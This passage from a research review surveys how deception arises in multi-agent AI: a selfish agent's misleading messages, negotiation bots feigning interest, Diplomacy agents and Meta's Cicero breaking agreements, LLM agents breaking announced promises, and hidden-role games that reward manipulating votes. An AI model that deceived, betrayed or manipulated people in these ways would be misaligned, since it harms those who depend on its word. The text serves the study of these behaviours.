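To find out what the messages meant, Blumenkamp and Prorok trained another network, the interpreter, on honest agents' messages. It learned to reconstruct what the sender had seen or, in path planning, the sender's goal. In their main examples, reconstructions from cooperative agents' messages scored 0.82 in coverage, 0.66 in split coverage and 1.00 in path planning, where 1 is perfect. Reconstructions from the selfish agent's messages scored 0.29, 0.11 and 0.32.

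The other agents read the selfish agent's messages in the team's code, so the false reading affected them even if a low score meant only that the selfish agent had invented its own code. Blumenkamp and Prorok also trained an interpreter on what an agent's network produced after combining all the messages it had received. This showed the agent's estimate of which cells the whole group had covered. In the coverage examples, a teammate's estimate scored 0.84 without the selfish agent's messages and 0.38 with them.

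The selfish agent's messages meet the functional definition of deception more clearly than anything in the robot experiments. They misled its teammates about the grid, and the agent learned to send them because the teammates' mistakes left it more cells to explore.

Blumenkamp and Prorok removed that benefit in a control experiment by putting the selfish agent alone in one half of a divided grid and the team in the other. The agents could still exchange messages but no longer competed for cells, and the selfish agent's messages made no difference to anyone's score. Selfishness therefore led to harmful messages only when the agents competed for the same limited resource.

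### What changed when the team could adapt

The third stage matters most for the claim about co-adaptation. Once the team resumed training, the selfish agent's score in the main task fell from 103.7 to 32.9, and the team recovered most of what it had lost. The team did better in both coverage tasks than it had with a silent selfish agent, and almost as well in path planning, so the false messages had essentially stopped harming it.

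*Efficacy in deceptive vocal exaggeration of human body size* notes that animals can avoid being deceived by ignoring a signal or by recalibrating their response to it. Blumenkamp and Prorok don't report which of these the team learned to do. The team could have recalibrated if the selfish agent's false messages followed a pattern, because consistently false messages can be nearly as informative as honest ones.

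The selfish agent also ended up with less than it had earned when silent. One likely reason is that it had learned movements that worked when the team believed its messages, and these no longer suited the team's new behaviour.

In this experiment, the manipulation arose while only the selfish agent could adapt, and it stopped benefiting that agent once its victims could adapt too. The result therefore counts against the claim that Hammond and colleagues use it to illustrate, that co-adaptation produces manipulation. It still matters for safety, because real systems may resemble the fixed team. A program that learned to trust messages during training, and stopped learning when its developers released it, could be just as easy for an adapting opponent to exploit.

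### Would a longer race bring the lies back?

In the second stage, a selfish agent adapted to a fixed team, and in the third, the team adapted to the policy the selfish agent had learned. Neither stage was an arms race, because only one side learned at a time. Blumenkamp and Prorok left training both sides together, and studying the equilibria this might reach, to future work.

Lies as damaging as those in the second stage would be unlikely to last. Members of a cooperative team with no communication scored 63.2 in coverage, 38.9 in split coverage and 22.4 in path planning, all higher than the scores of the team that believed the selfish agent. A team could therefore protect itself by ignoring every message, and the selfish agent would then have nothing to gain from lying.

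But ignoring every message hurts the team when honest ones are useful. In split coverage, communication raised a cooperative team member's score from 38.9 to 52.9. A selfish agent might keep the team listening by telling the truth most of the time and lying only when it stood to gain a lot. It might also learn to make its false messages look like honest ones. Agents combine the messages they receive, so a team that couldn't tell which were false would have to either distrust its honest members too or accept some false messages.

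The robots' signals and responses evolved against each other for a long time. Their lights became much less informative, but some robots kept following them. *The evolution of manipulative cheating* raises the possibility of repeated cycles of manipulation and suppression. In one of its simulations, new kinds of manipulation appeared at random times, and a mutation that could suppress each one appeared 400 generations later. Both timings were inputs to the simulation, so it doesn't show how often a learning agent would find a new trick or how quickly its victims would respond.

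If both sides kept learning, some deception would probably return, but not the large gains the selfish agent made against a fixed team. The amount of deception should depend on how much the team would lose by no longer listening. In the main coverage task, communication added only about 6% to a cooperative team member's score, compared with 36% in split coverage. If this reasoning is right, more deception should survive in split coverage.

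## Bargaining and Diplomacy: feigned interest and broken agreements

In 1982, economists worked out how much a listener can still learn from a speaker who has a reason to mislead, for the case of cheap talk. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats cheap talk, in which the speaker can lie without a direct penalty and nobody can check the claim, as one of two extremes. At the other extreme, the speaker can keep quiet but can't lie.

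### Why adapted listeners get vague messages

Suppose an adviser knows how severe a coming flood will be, on a scale from 0 to 1. The mayor knows only that every severity is equally likely. The adviser sends a message, and the mayor then decides how much to spend on defences. If the severity is x and the spending is y, the mayor loses (y − x)² and the adviser loses (y − x − 0.1)², so the adviser always wants the mayor to spend 0.1 more than is best for the mayor.

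If the mayor believed every report, the adviser would add 0.1 to the truth and get its way. A mayor who noticed this would start subtracting 0.1, and the adviser would then add 0.2. This can't go on forever, because no report can exceed 1. As the exaggeration grows, more floods get the top report, so the mayor learns less from it.

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that under standard assumptions, in every equilibrium the sender divides the scale into ranges and in effect reveals only which range the truth lies in.

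In the flood example, there can be at most two ranges, "low" and "high". Call the dividing point t. A mayor who hears "low" spends the middle of the lower range, t/2, and one who hears "high" spends (1 + t)/2. When the severity is exactly t, the adviser must be indifferent between the two messages, so its preferred spending, t + 0.1, must lie halfway between the two amounts:

t + 0.1 = (1 + 2t)/4

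This gives t = 0.3. The mayor spends 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high". An adviser that sees a severity of 0.3 wants 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both amounts. It prefers to say "low" for any milder flood and "high" for any worse one, so it has no reason to misreport the range.

The same reasoning shows that each range must be longer than the one below it by four times the bias, here 0.4. Three ranges would need a total length of more than 1.2 (0 + 0.4 + 0.8), but the scale is only 1 long. If the bias is 0.25 or more, even two ranges don't fit. The mayor then learns nothing and spends 0.5 whatever the adviser says.

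| What happens (bias 0.1) | Mayor's average loss | Adviser's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| The adviser tells the truth and the mayor believes it | 0 | 0.010 |
| The adviser adds 0.1 and the mayor believes it | 0.009 | 0.000 |
| Equilibrium with two messages | 0.031 | 0.041 |
| The mayor ignores the adviser | 0.083 | 0.093 |

In equilibrium, the adviser is vague but doesn't fool the mayor, who hears "high" and correctly concludes that the severity is between 0.3 and 1. Lasting deception therefore needs a receiver that is naive, has limited ability to work out the sender's incentives, or adapts too slowly.

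Surprisingly, the gullible mayor in the second row loses less than the wary one in the third, because a small, steady exaggeration still carries a lot of information. The adviser would also do better if it could bind itself to tell the truth than it does in equilibrium. Distrust leaves both worse off, so both would gain from a way to make promises credible.

### Feigned interest in worthless items

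In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) at Facebook had two learning agents negotiate in ordinary English over how to divide five to seven books, hats and balls. The items were worth a total of 10 points to each agent, but neither could see how the other valued them. If they failed to agree, both scored 0.

The researchers collected 5,808 dialogues between people and trained a neural network to imitate them. The network wrote fluently but gave in too easily. They then improved it in two ways.

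- In reinforcement learning, the agent held 4,086 practice negotiations, with its score as the reward.
- In planning, the agent thought up ten possible replies during a negotiation, simulated five ways the conversation might continue after each, and sent the reply with the best average result.

Lewis and colleagues called the practice negotiations self-play, but only one agent learned. Its partner was a fixed copy of the imitation model, because the agents' language drifted away from English when both learned. The learning agent also went back to imitating people after every four updates to keep its English intact.

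| Agent | Score against the imitation model | Imitation model's score | Score against people | People's score | Deals reached with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 | 5.5 | 4.7 | 5.8 | 76.5% |
| With reinforcement learning | 7.1 | 4.2 | 4.3 | 5.0 | 67.3% |
| With planning | 7.3 | 5.1 | 5.2 | 5.4 | 72.1% |
| With both | 8.3 | 4.2 | 4.6 | 4.2 | 57.2% |

The agent with both improvements scored nearly twice as much as the imitation model it had practiced against. Against people, it scored slightly less than the agent that only imitated. It won better terms when it got a deal, but people often walked away with nothing rather than give in to a stubborn opponent, while the imitation model rarely walked away. Repeating a demand also worked better on the imitation model than on people.

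Lewis and colleagues found "numerous cases" in which an agent showed interest in an item that was worthless to it, then gave the item up as if making a concession. In their example, the agent valued only the two hats, at 5 points each. It first asked for everything except the ball. When the person refused, it asked for just the hats and offered the rest, and the person accepted. The agent scored 10 points and the person scored 6.

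Nobody had programmed this tactic, and Lewis and colleagues concluded that their agents had learned to deceive simply by pursuing their goals. The example is weaker evidence than it looks, because an honest opening request for the hats would have offered the person the same deal, so it isn't clear that the pretence gained anything. The person also said that the ball wouldn't give them anything, when it was worth 2 points to them, so people evidently misstate their interests in this game too, even if Lewis and colleagues describe the human dialogues as generally honest. Without a count of how often the imitation model feigned interest, we can't tell how much of the tactic came from reinforcement learning.

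The agents also sometimes began a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counter-offer, which shows more clearly how a fixed partner affects training. In the human dialogues, such openings usually came just before the end, so an agent that simulated its partner from those dialogues would expect the offer to succeed. But the people who received these messages found them frustrating.

### Agreements in Diplomacy

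Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players each control a European power before the First World War. Only one player can win, by controlling a majority of the cities called supply centres. Every turn, the players negotiate in private and then reveal their moves simultaneously. They are not bound by their promises. Units can support attacks by their own side or by other players, so progress usually requires an ally.

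In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) used Diplomacy to study broken agreements. They started with DeepMind agents that had learned to play without communication, first by imitating people and then through reinforcement learning. They froze these agents' policies and added one of two ways to make agreements about the next turn.

- In a peace agreement, two players promise not to attack each other. It takes effect if both propose it.
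- In a move agreement, two players specify exactly what all their units will do. Each player can propose one to every other player, but can accept only one per turn.

To choose an agreement, an agent simulates the next turn with and without it and estimates each player's chance of winning. For move agreements, it looks for the one with the largest product of the two players' gains, a rule called the Nash bargaining solution. For example, an agreement that raised their chances by 4 and 1 percentage points would score 4, and one that raised them by 2 and 3 points would score 6. The second is more balanced, so the other player is more likely to accept it.

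At first, agreements were binding. Agents that could make peace agreements won up to 56% more often than agents that couldn't communicate, and those that could make agreements about moves won up to 2.49 times as often.

Kramár and colleagues then let some agents break their agreements. A simple deviator negotiates like the other agents but chooses its moves as if it had made no agreement. A conditional deviator works out its best move assuming that its partner will keep the agreement, and breaks the agreement whenever this looks even slightly better than keeping it. Conditional deviators won two or three times as often as agents that always kept their agreements.

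### What punishment did to betrayal

The honest agents in those games kept trusting players that had just betrayed them. Kramár and colleagues built two kinds of agent that respond to betrayal. The first refuses further agreements with any player that has broken one, which greatly reduced the deviators' advantage and in some groups reversed it.

The second kind, a sanctioning agent, retaliates for the rest of the game. It normally picks the move that gives it the best chance of winning, but after a betrayal it maximises its own chance minus the betrayer's. Suppose one move would give it a 20% chance and the betrayer 30%, while another would give them 18% and 20%. A sanctioning agent would choose the second, giving up 2 percentage points to take 10 away from the betrayer. When most players were sanctioning agents, conditional deviators won less often than the sanctioning agents did.

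The deviators had not yet adapted to being punished. Kramár and colleagues therefore introduced a learned deviator, which keeps all its agreements until the immediate gain from betrayal is large enough and the players it would anger are weak enough. It then becomes a conditional deviator. They tested many pairs of thresholds for gain and weakness against six sanctioning agents, playing more than 40,000 games per pair, and kept the best pair.

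| Learned deviator against six sanctioning agents | Peace agreements | Move agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements it kept | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Average turn on which it broke one | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of games with a betrayal | 101 turns | 110 turns |
| Games it won after betraying someone | 53.1% | 52.6% |
| How much more often it won than a sanctioning agent | 1.7% | 1.0% |

Adapting to punishment led the deviator to break only two or three agreements in every thousand. It broke them mostly late in the game, when its victims had little time or strength left to retaliate. It won more than half the games in which it broke an agreement, although it was likely to be doing well already when it chose to do so. Human Diplomacy players sometimes do the same, keeping their promises until one decisive betrayal near the end.

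These results favour the view that adaptation by victims discourages deception, but the researchers did much of the adapting. They designed the punishment and made the sanctioning agents keep their own agreements. Only the two thresholds were tuned, and the sanctioning agents had no chance to respond to the result.

If all the agents kept learning, honesty might erode. An agent that punishes a betrayer gives up some of its own reward, so it could gain by leaving the punishment to others. A sanctioning agent could also gain by occasionally breaking its own agreements. Kramár and colleagues found that a population of sanctioning agents was only close to an equilibrium, and suggested that repeated games against the same opponents might make cooperation more stable. A betrayer would then risk punishment in later games as well as in the last few turns of the current one.

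### How Cicero learned to negotiate

Meta's program Cicero played the full version of Diplomacy, with free conversation in English. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, describes the 40 games Cicero played anonymously in an online league in 2022. Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game.

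Only part of Cicero came from self-play. Its messages came from a language model pretrained on internet text and then trained on 40,408 human games containing 12.9 million messages. Its planning relied on reinforcement learning through self-play, with a penalty for straying too far from human play. In games with several human players, an agent trained without human data can learn conventions that its potential allies don't share. An earlier self-play program was superhuman in two-player versions of Diplomacy but did poorly in games with several human players.

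The designers linked the two parts in three steps through "intents", the moves Cicero planned for itself and the moves it wanted from the player it was addressing.

1. They trained a model to infer a player's moves from their conversation. For this they used only situations in which a lie detector judged that the player was telling the truth about their orders.
2. They used this model to label every human message with the moves it implied. If a player falsely promised support, for example, the label would ideally still say "support".
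3. They trained the language model to write messages that fit these labels. During a game, the planner supplied the moves, so a promise of support should appear only when Cicero actually planned to give it.

Bakhtin and colleagues say that basing messages on Cicero's real plan for the turn "maximizes Cicero's honesty". Doing so also risked giving away an attack. Partly for this reason, filters then removed messages that were nonsensical, inconsistent with the plan or strategically poor.

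Two features of this design made broken promises possible. Cicero revised its plan every time it sent or received a message, so a promise that was honest when made could be false a few minutes later. The planner also chose moves only for the current turn. The intents for later turns came from a model that imitated people, so a promise about those turns might not match what the planner later chose.

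### Did Cicero deceive people?

Meta said it had trained Cicero to be "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners" and that it would "never intentionally backstab" its allies. Park, Goldstein and colleagues read the game transcripts and disputed this in their preprint *AI Deception*. They called Cicero "an expert liar" and gave three kinds of example.

In one planned deception, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England was convinced, Cicero told Germany that France and Germany were ready to attack.

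Cicero agreed with England to keep a zone demilitarised, then quickly suggested to Germany that they attack England. In another game, playing Austria, it attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. When the Russian player asked why, Cicero replied that it had expected Russia to betray it first.

Cicero lied about itself. After it broke down for ten minutes, a player asked where it had been, and it answered that it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

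The broken agreements are consistent with a program that keeps revising its plans and doesn't have to tell anyone when it does, but they would still mislead an ally that relied on them. The girlfriend message is plainly false, though people make similar excuses in chat. Park and colleagues suggest that it may have helped Cicero by making it seem human. There is no sign that Cicero's training had rewarded such lies, so the message fits the functional definition of deception poorly.

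The North Sea case is the strongest. Park and colleagues point out that Cicero can't simply have changed its mind, because it made the promise to England after planning the attack with Germany. But a transcript doesn't show which moves Cicero had planned when it wrote to England. Cicero computes these plans and they can be logged, so comparing each promise with the plan at that moment would test intent more directly.

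### How often Cicero broke its word

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) measured whether Cicero lied more than a human player would, which selected transcripts can't show. The study used 24 new games, each with two to four people and Cicero playing the remaining powers. The human players knew that at least one opponent was a program. They marked which of their own messages were lies and which of the messages they received seemed to be lies.

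The researchers also trained a program to extract promised moves from messages and compare them with the moves that followed. It counted any mismatch as a broken commitment, including when the sender had changed plans without saying so.

| Sender | Recipient | Messages | Broken commitments detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero | Human | 6,960 | 0.76% |
| Cicero | Cicero | 13,319 | 0.57% |
| Human | Cicero | 5,151 | 1.2% |
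| Human | Human | 2,276 | 1.5% |

By this measure, Cicero broke commitments to people about half as often as people broke commitments to one another. Yet the human players thought that 14.4% of Cicero's messages were lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. They were poor judges of lying, and spotted only five of the 45 messages between people that the senders had marked as lies.

The exact rates are unreliable. When Wongkamjan and colleagues checked the detector, only 51% of the broken commitments it flagged were real, and it missed 29% of the real ones. It looked back only one message and covered only specific moves, so it could not catch a false promise of alliance. It might also have missed Cicero's deception in the North Sea, which depended on a longer conversation with two players. The study is good evidence that Cicero did not break simple promises unusually often, but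 weaker evidence about elaborate schemes.

Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, and its tactics seem to have mattered far more than its ability to outwit people in conversation. Its suggestions changed a human player's planned moves 10.9% of the time, while people's suggestions did so 21.1% of the time. In 180 separate games among copies of Cicero, the best form of communication added only about 0.2 supply centres, while playing France instead of a middling power added 2.8. Park and colleagues do say that repeated deception helped Cicero to one overwhelming victory.

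The people adapted to Cicero by lying to it more often. About 5% of their messages to Cicero were deliberate lies, compared with about 2% of their messages to one another. Wongkamjan and colleagues think players lied to Cicero more because they believed it didn't hold grudges. Similarly, the deviators in the earlier experiments did well until their victims began to punish them.

A later paper, *Should I Trust You?* (2025), describes a method that uses a reward model from Cicero to flag proposals that are probably deceptive. Deception in Diplomacy works only if the victim doesn't notice it, so better detection would reduce what a liar can gain.

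### Public promises among language models

Language models can also adapt during a game, without further training, by using notes on earlier rounds. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such agents keep public promises. Groups of five agents played one of six games for ten rounds. The agents ran on GPT-5.2, Llama-4-Maverick or Claude-Opus-4.6. Some groups used a single model, and others mixed two.

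In each round, every agent first wrote a private plan, including what it would do and say. The agents then announced their intended actions one after another. Finally, each agent chose an action, which could differ from the one it had announced. After seeing everyone's actions and earnings, the agents rated their trust in one another from 1 to 5 and wrote short comments, which appeared in their instructions for the next round.

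One of the games was the Diner's Dilemma, in which five diners split a bill equally. An expensive dish gives 10 points of enjoyment and costs 8, while a cheap one gives 5 and costs 2. Switching to the expensive dish adds 5 points of enjoyment but only 1.2 to the diner's share of the bill, since the extra 6 is split five ways, so each diner does better by ordering it whatever the others order. But if everyone orders it, each diner nets 2 points, less than the 3 they would get if everyone ordered the cheap dish.

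Agents usually planned their lies. In the conditions where they broke their announcements most often, they had privately planned more than 90% of those breaks in advance. No model was consistently honest or dishonest. In groups of a single model, Claude broke none of its announcements in one game and 61.9% in another, while Llama's rate ranged from about 10% to 98.6%. The private planning stage may have encouraged lying, because agents had to state separately what they would do and what they would say. Agents also had instructions to maximise their own outcomes.

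Broken announcements weren't always selfish. In the Diner's Dilemma, GPT and Llama agents both broke their word more than 96% of the time. GPT agents announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one, earning 2 each. Llama agents mostly did the reverse and earned almost 3 each.

The next table shows how some of the single-model groups changed. In the Public Goods game, agents start with 5 tokens and can put them in a pool, which grows by half and is shared equally. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, everyone loses heavily unless at least one agent volunteers. In Weakest Link, effort reduces an agent's own payoff, and the reward depends on the lowest effort in the group.

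| Game | Model | Announcements broken, first round | Announcements broken, last round | Average payoff, first round | Average payoff, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | GPT | 90% | 92% | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Diner's Dilemma | Claude | 100% | 21% | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Public Goods | GPT | 97% | 5% | 5.12 | 5.03 |
| Public Goods | Claude | 100% | 8% | 5.00 | 6.07 |
| Public Goods | Llama | 89% | 90% | 5.99 | 5.21 |
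| Weakest Link | Llama | 72% | 10% | 2.08 | 2.65 |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | GPT | 10% | 33% | −0.12 | −1.53 |

The share of broken announcements fell by more than ten percentage points in 10 of the 18 single-model groups and rose by that much in only one. Repeated play therefore tended to make these agents more honest, though not necessarily more cooperative. By the last round of Public Goods, GPT agents contributed almost nothing and mostly said so. Claude agents also became honest, but their payoffs imply that they contributed about two tokens each.

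### Gaps between models that didn't close

Earnings differed widely within some mixed groups. In the Diner's Dilemma, a single Llama agent that announced first among four GPT agents averaged 0.82 a round, while the GPT agents averaged 2.37. Among four Claude agents, it averaged 0.02 and they averaged 2.62. These gaps appeared in the first round and lasted for all ten. Llama did even worse when it announced last, after hearing everyone else. A single Claude agent among GPT agents, however, earned exactly what they did.

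Shi and colleagues think that Llama treated announcements as commitments and adjusted to them, while GPT and Claude treated them as cheap talk. According to the theory, a deceiver needs the kind of naive trust they attribute to Llama.

Their detailed results don't fully support this explanation. The earnings match what would happen if the other four agents always ordered the expensive dish, while Llama ordered the cheap one about 31% of the time among GPT agents and 52% among Claude agents. Llama therefore lost more to the Claude agents, even though their deception rate in these groups was only 14%, compared with 79% for the GPT agents. Its losses to Claude seem to have come largely from cooperating with agents that openly refused to cooperate.

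In one arrangement, with two Llama agents and three GPT agents, the gap also reversed, and the Llama agents earned 2.85 more a round. Gaps were smaller in most of the other games, and Shi and colleagues say that such exploitation depends on the structure of the game.

Shi and colleagues report that in mixed groups of Claude and GPT, both models at first announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one about 90% of the time, but by the fourth round both announced that they were ordering the expensive dish. Not every group can have changed that quickly, because in some a model's deception rate averaged more than 60% over the ten rounds.

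The lack of self-correction thus applies more to earnings than to lying. The result also covers only ten rounds of adaptation through written notes, which recorded how trustworthy the other agents seemed, not which of an agent's own choices had worked. Training the exploited model further might have closed the gap, but Shi and colleagues didn't try this.

They limit their claims to three models, six games, groups of five and ten rounds. They also warn that a model's private plan is also generated text, and may not reflect how the model reached its decision. For both reasons, they say nobody should cite their rates as estimates of how often deployed systems deceive.

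## Hidden-role games: agents whose role requires lying

In Werewolf, also called Mafia, a player who admits to being a werewolf will almost certainly lose, whereas a Diplomacy player can win without breaking a promise. A few players are secretly werewolves and know one another. The others are villagers, most of whom know only their own role. Each night the werewolves kill a villager, and each day the survivors talk and then vote to eliminate someone. The villagers win if they eliminate every werewolf, and the werewolves win once there are enough of them to control the vote. In the video game Among Us, crewmates carry out tasks around a map while one or more impostors try to kill them unseen. When someone finds a body, the players discuss it and vote.

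Researchers like these games because the conversation is open-ended but the software records every player's role and who won, so they can score both lying and lie detection without relying on a judge's opinion.

Hidden-role games require some players to lie, so deception in them is weak evidence of how a model would behave where lying isn't part of the rules, such as when it competes for customers. The games are more informative about how skill at deception grows and whether detection improves as quickly.

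Winning doesn't prove that an agent lies skilfully. If the daily vote eliminates someone at random, 3 mafia among 16 players win 57.6% of the time without fooling anyone (Huang and Xiao, 2026, *Communication Shapes Collective Inference in Self-Adapting LLM Societies*).

### How models lie before training

Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, ran 1,100 text-based games of Among Us in which the language model Llama 3.2 played every role. They told the model the rules and its goal but did not train it on the game. Another model, Gemini, then sorted the deceptive statements by type.

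| Type | What the speaker does | Share of deceptive statements |
|---|---|---|
| Equivocation | Misleads by being vague, without saying anything false | 91.2% |
| Falsification | Says something it knows is false | 2.2% |
| Concealment | Leaves out a relevant fact | 0.7% |
| Unclassified or missing | – | 6.0% |

Impostors were much more likely to say that they had been near a room but hadn't really seen what happened than to invent an alibi. Milkowski and Weninger suggest that safety training penalises outright falsehoods but leaves room for vagueness. They didn't test this by comparing models with different training. Equivocation was also the most common type among crewmates, so some of it may be ordinary vagueness.

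Impostors won most of the games, but none of the three types of deception predicted who would win. Equivocation was more common in games where players voted out more people, which Milkowski and Weninger interpret as a response to suspicion. This may be partly because each of these votes follows a discussion, so such games contain more talk of every kind.

Models can be bolder when someone accuses them directly. Costa and Vicente (2025), in *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*, reduced Mafia to a single argument between three players. A detective knows who the mafioso is, the mafioso denies it, and a villager has to decide whom to believe. They found that a simple formula predicts the mafioso's chance of winning, p, fairly well:

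ln(p / (1 − p)) = v × (m − d)

Here m is the mafioso's skill at deceiving, d is the detective's skill at getting the truth across, and v is how strongly the villager responds to the difference between m and d. If m exceeds d by 1, the mafioso wins 73% of games when v is 1 and 88% when v is 2. A more responsive villager is easier to fool when the mafioso is more skilled than the detective, so v doesn't purely measure lie detection.

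Across 14,000 games among ten models, mafiosi almost always responded to the detective's accusation by accusing the detective. Larger models weren't reliably better at telling who was lying. As the villager, Grok 3 Mini, a small model, was right 85.7% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4 was right 50.6% of the time, which is about chance.

### Paying agents to mislead

In *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games*, Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser (2022) trained agents from scratch, so the agents had no human writing to learn lying from. Their game, Rescue the General, has three teams in its main scenario and no chat. Soldiers can only move around a grid and shoot, so they must judge one another by these actions.

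- Four blue soldiers know the direction of a general. They earn up to 10 points for dragging him to the edge of the map, which takes at least two of them.
- One red soldier doesn't know where the general is. It earns 10 points for killing him and loses 10 if blue rescues him.
- One green soldier earns a point for each tree it harvests and gains nothing from the general's fate.

Red can see which team nearby soldiers belong to. Blue and green can't, even when the soldier is a teammate.

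In half of the eight training runs, red also earned a bonus for Bayesian belief manipulation, which means acting so that observers become less likely to think it is red. For each observer, red estimates

ρ = π_red(a) / Σ_z π_z(a) P(z)

Here π_z(a) is the probability that a soldier on team z would take action a in red's situation, and P(z) is the observer's current probability that red is on team z. By Bayes' rule, the action multiplies the observer's belief that the soldier is red by ρ. The bonus is −ln ρ, which is positive when suspicion falls and negative when it rises.

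Suppose a blue observer starts out knowing that the other five soldiers are 20% red, 20% green and 60% blue. The table uses invented probabilities for two actions.

| Action | Chance that a red, green or blue soldier would do it | ρ | Bonus | Observer's belief that the soldier is red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walks with a blue soldier toward the general | 10%, 10%, 50% | 0.29 | +1.22 | Falls to 6% |
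| Shoots at a blue soldier | 50%, 10%, 5% | 3.33 | −1.20 | Rises to 67% |

Red bases these estimates on what it thinks the observer knows about red's situation. Shooting toward the general reveals little if the observer doesn't realise the general is there.

By the end of training, blue soldiers gave the players' true roles an average probability of 0.617 when red had the bonus, compared with 0.707 when it didn't. A soldier that ignored everyone's behaviour and only counted the teams would score 0.659. Aitchison and colleagues conclude that the deceptive red left blue worse informed than if it had seen nothing. This is uncertain because 0.659 is within the 0.08 margin of error on the 0.617.

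The bonus raised red's average score from −8.71 to −7.21, but the scoring rules imply that red still lost more than four games in five.

Red's deception in these runs is weak evidence about whether competition produces deception, because the designers rewarded it directly. The runs without the bonus are a better test, and in those red did not learn to disguise itself. Aitchison and colleagues suggest that deception was either less useful to red than they had expected or too hard to learn. Red scored higher with the bonus, so it evidently had something to gain from deception, which slightly favours the second explanation.

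Green's behavior was more surprising. It acted honestly at first but became increasingly deceptive about its role, although it had no bonus and its task didn't require deception. Aitchison and colleagues suspect that red began to impersonate green, which made blue hostile to green, so green had to hide its identity to survive. If so, mutual adaptation led green to deceive. The researchers didn't test this explanation, and it best fits the runs with the bonus, because red didn't learn to disguise itself without the bonus.

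### Training both sides to talk

In *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on a version of Among Us with four crewmates and one impostor, using no examples of human play. A reward for winning does little to identify which remarks in a discussion helped, so they added two more training signals for the crewmates.

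- For listening, the software asks each crewmate between messages whom it would vote for. If the crewmate gives the real impostor a probability of p, it receives a penalty of −ln p, which shrinks as p approaches 1.
- For speaking, a crewmate earns the change in the total probability that living crewmates give to the real impostor. If three crewmates give it 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 before a message and 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6 afterwards, the total rises from 0.9 to 1.6 and the speaker earns 0.7.

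Crewmates trained with both signals won twice as often as those trained only with the game's own rewards. Most of the gain came from the listening signal. Without it, even a model that could initially identify impostors ended up voting for everyone with equal probability.

The crewmates also learned to make up evidence against the real impostor, even though their role didn't require lying. This fits the speaking reward, which they get for leading others to suspect the right player, whether or not what they say is true.

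Sarkar and colleagues then trained impostors with the speaking reward reversed, so that they earned more when crewmates became less suspicious of them. The two sides trained in turn against earlier versions of each other. Impostors learned to imitate the way crewmates talked and to accuse them in return, and crewmates who hadn't seen the murder sometimes believed the impostors.

The crew's win rate nevertheless settled between 51% and 56% after a few rounds. Untrained impostors had already made some counter-accusations, perhaps because they copied earlier speakers, so training seems to have strengthened an existing behavior. The designers had again directly rewarded misleading others.

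Agents can also get better at detecting impostors without understanding lies. When all four crewmates trained together, they sometimes learned to stay silent and vote for whoever spoke, which was always the impostor. This strategy won nearly every game at first, but it would fail as soon as the impostor learned to keep quiet. Sarkar and colleagues prevented the strategy by keeping one crewmate's policy fixed.

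### Is winning enough of a reward?

In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested whether competition alone is enough to teach these skills. In six hidden-role games, they trained one player with a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, while fixed language models played the other roles.

The results were unstable. In Werewolf, the win rate reached about 88% but finished near 38%. In Avalon, where a team of good players tries to complete missions despite hidden saboteurs, it rose from about 23% to 39%. Secret Hitler, a game of elections and hidden allegiances, had the highest final win rate, at about 63%. Win rates in the other three games finished near 50% without steady improvement. Zhang and colleagues blame the reward, because a player can argue well and lose through a teammate's mistake, or argue badly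 and still win.

The Assassin role in Avalon supports this explanation. The Assassin can win at the last moment by correctly naming Merlin, a good player who knows who is evil. Its result depends heavily on that one guess, and rewarding wins steadily improved its play. It learned to say very little before guessing.

Zhang and colleagues then added rewards for two social skills, working out hidden roles and getting others to vote as intended. In one test, they trained a player who knew the werewolf's identity to direct votes toward someone else. All five models improved, though some only slightly. When every player on the good side trained with both kinds of reward, its win rate in six-player Werewolf rose from about 25% to nearly 100%. That comparison changes more than one thing, because the earlier experiment trained a single player, while the later one trained a whole side and also rewarded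 events close to winning, such as voting out a werewolf. Zhang and colleagues say that rewarding only wins was unstable in preliminary runs of the later experiment.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-agent KTO*, also used more specific feedback, training models on Werewolf responses marked as desirable or unacceptable.

*Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026), which came out a month after the study by Zhang and colleagues, reports much better results from training on wins and losses. The researchers first trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to imitate stronger models' moves in games those models had won, which raised its win rate in three hidden-role games from 33% to 57%. Reinforcement learning, with a reward based on the game's result and a penalty for invalid moves, then raised it to 81%. In three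 games the model hadn't trained on, reinforcement learning raised its win rate from 40% after imitation to 54%.

The head start from imitation may explain why He and colleagues succeeded, although they didn't test the reward without it. Both studies mainly used fixed opponents, so neither result shows what an autocurriculum would teach. He and colleagues also tried self-play, with one model controlling both teams. The model improved quickly, but after about 90 updates it broke down and produced text until it hit the length limit. Sarkar and colleagues likewise had to penalise their models for drifting away from English. The models in both studies learned from rivalry, but the designers also had to supply competent starting play or more specific feedback, and keep the language coherent.

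### Does detection keep pace?

He and colleagues tested each side against both the opponent it had trained with and a new one. The table pools all six games.

| Side | Opponent | Win rate after imitation | Win rate after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, looking for hidden players | Training opponent | 44.4% | 61.1% |
| Majority, looking for hidden players | New opponent | 40.8% | 57.2% |
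| Hidden players | Training opponent | 51.9% | 74.4% |
| Hidden players | New opponent | 37.5% | 37.5% |

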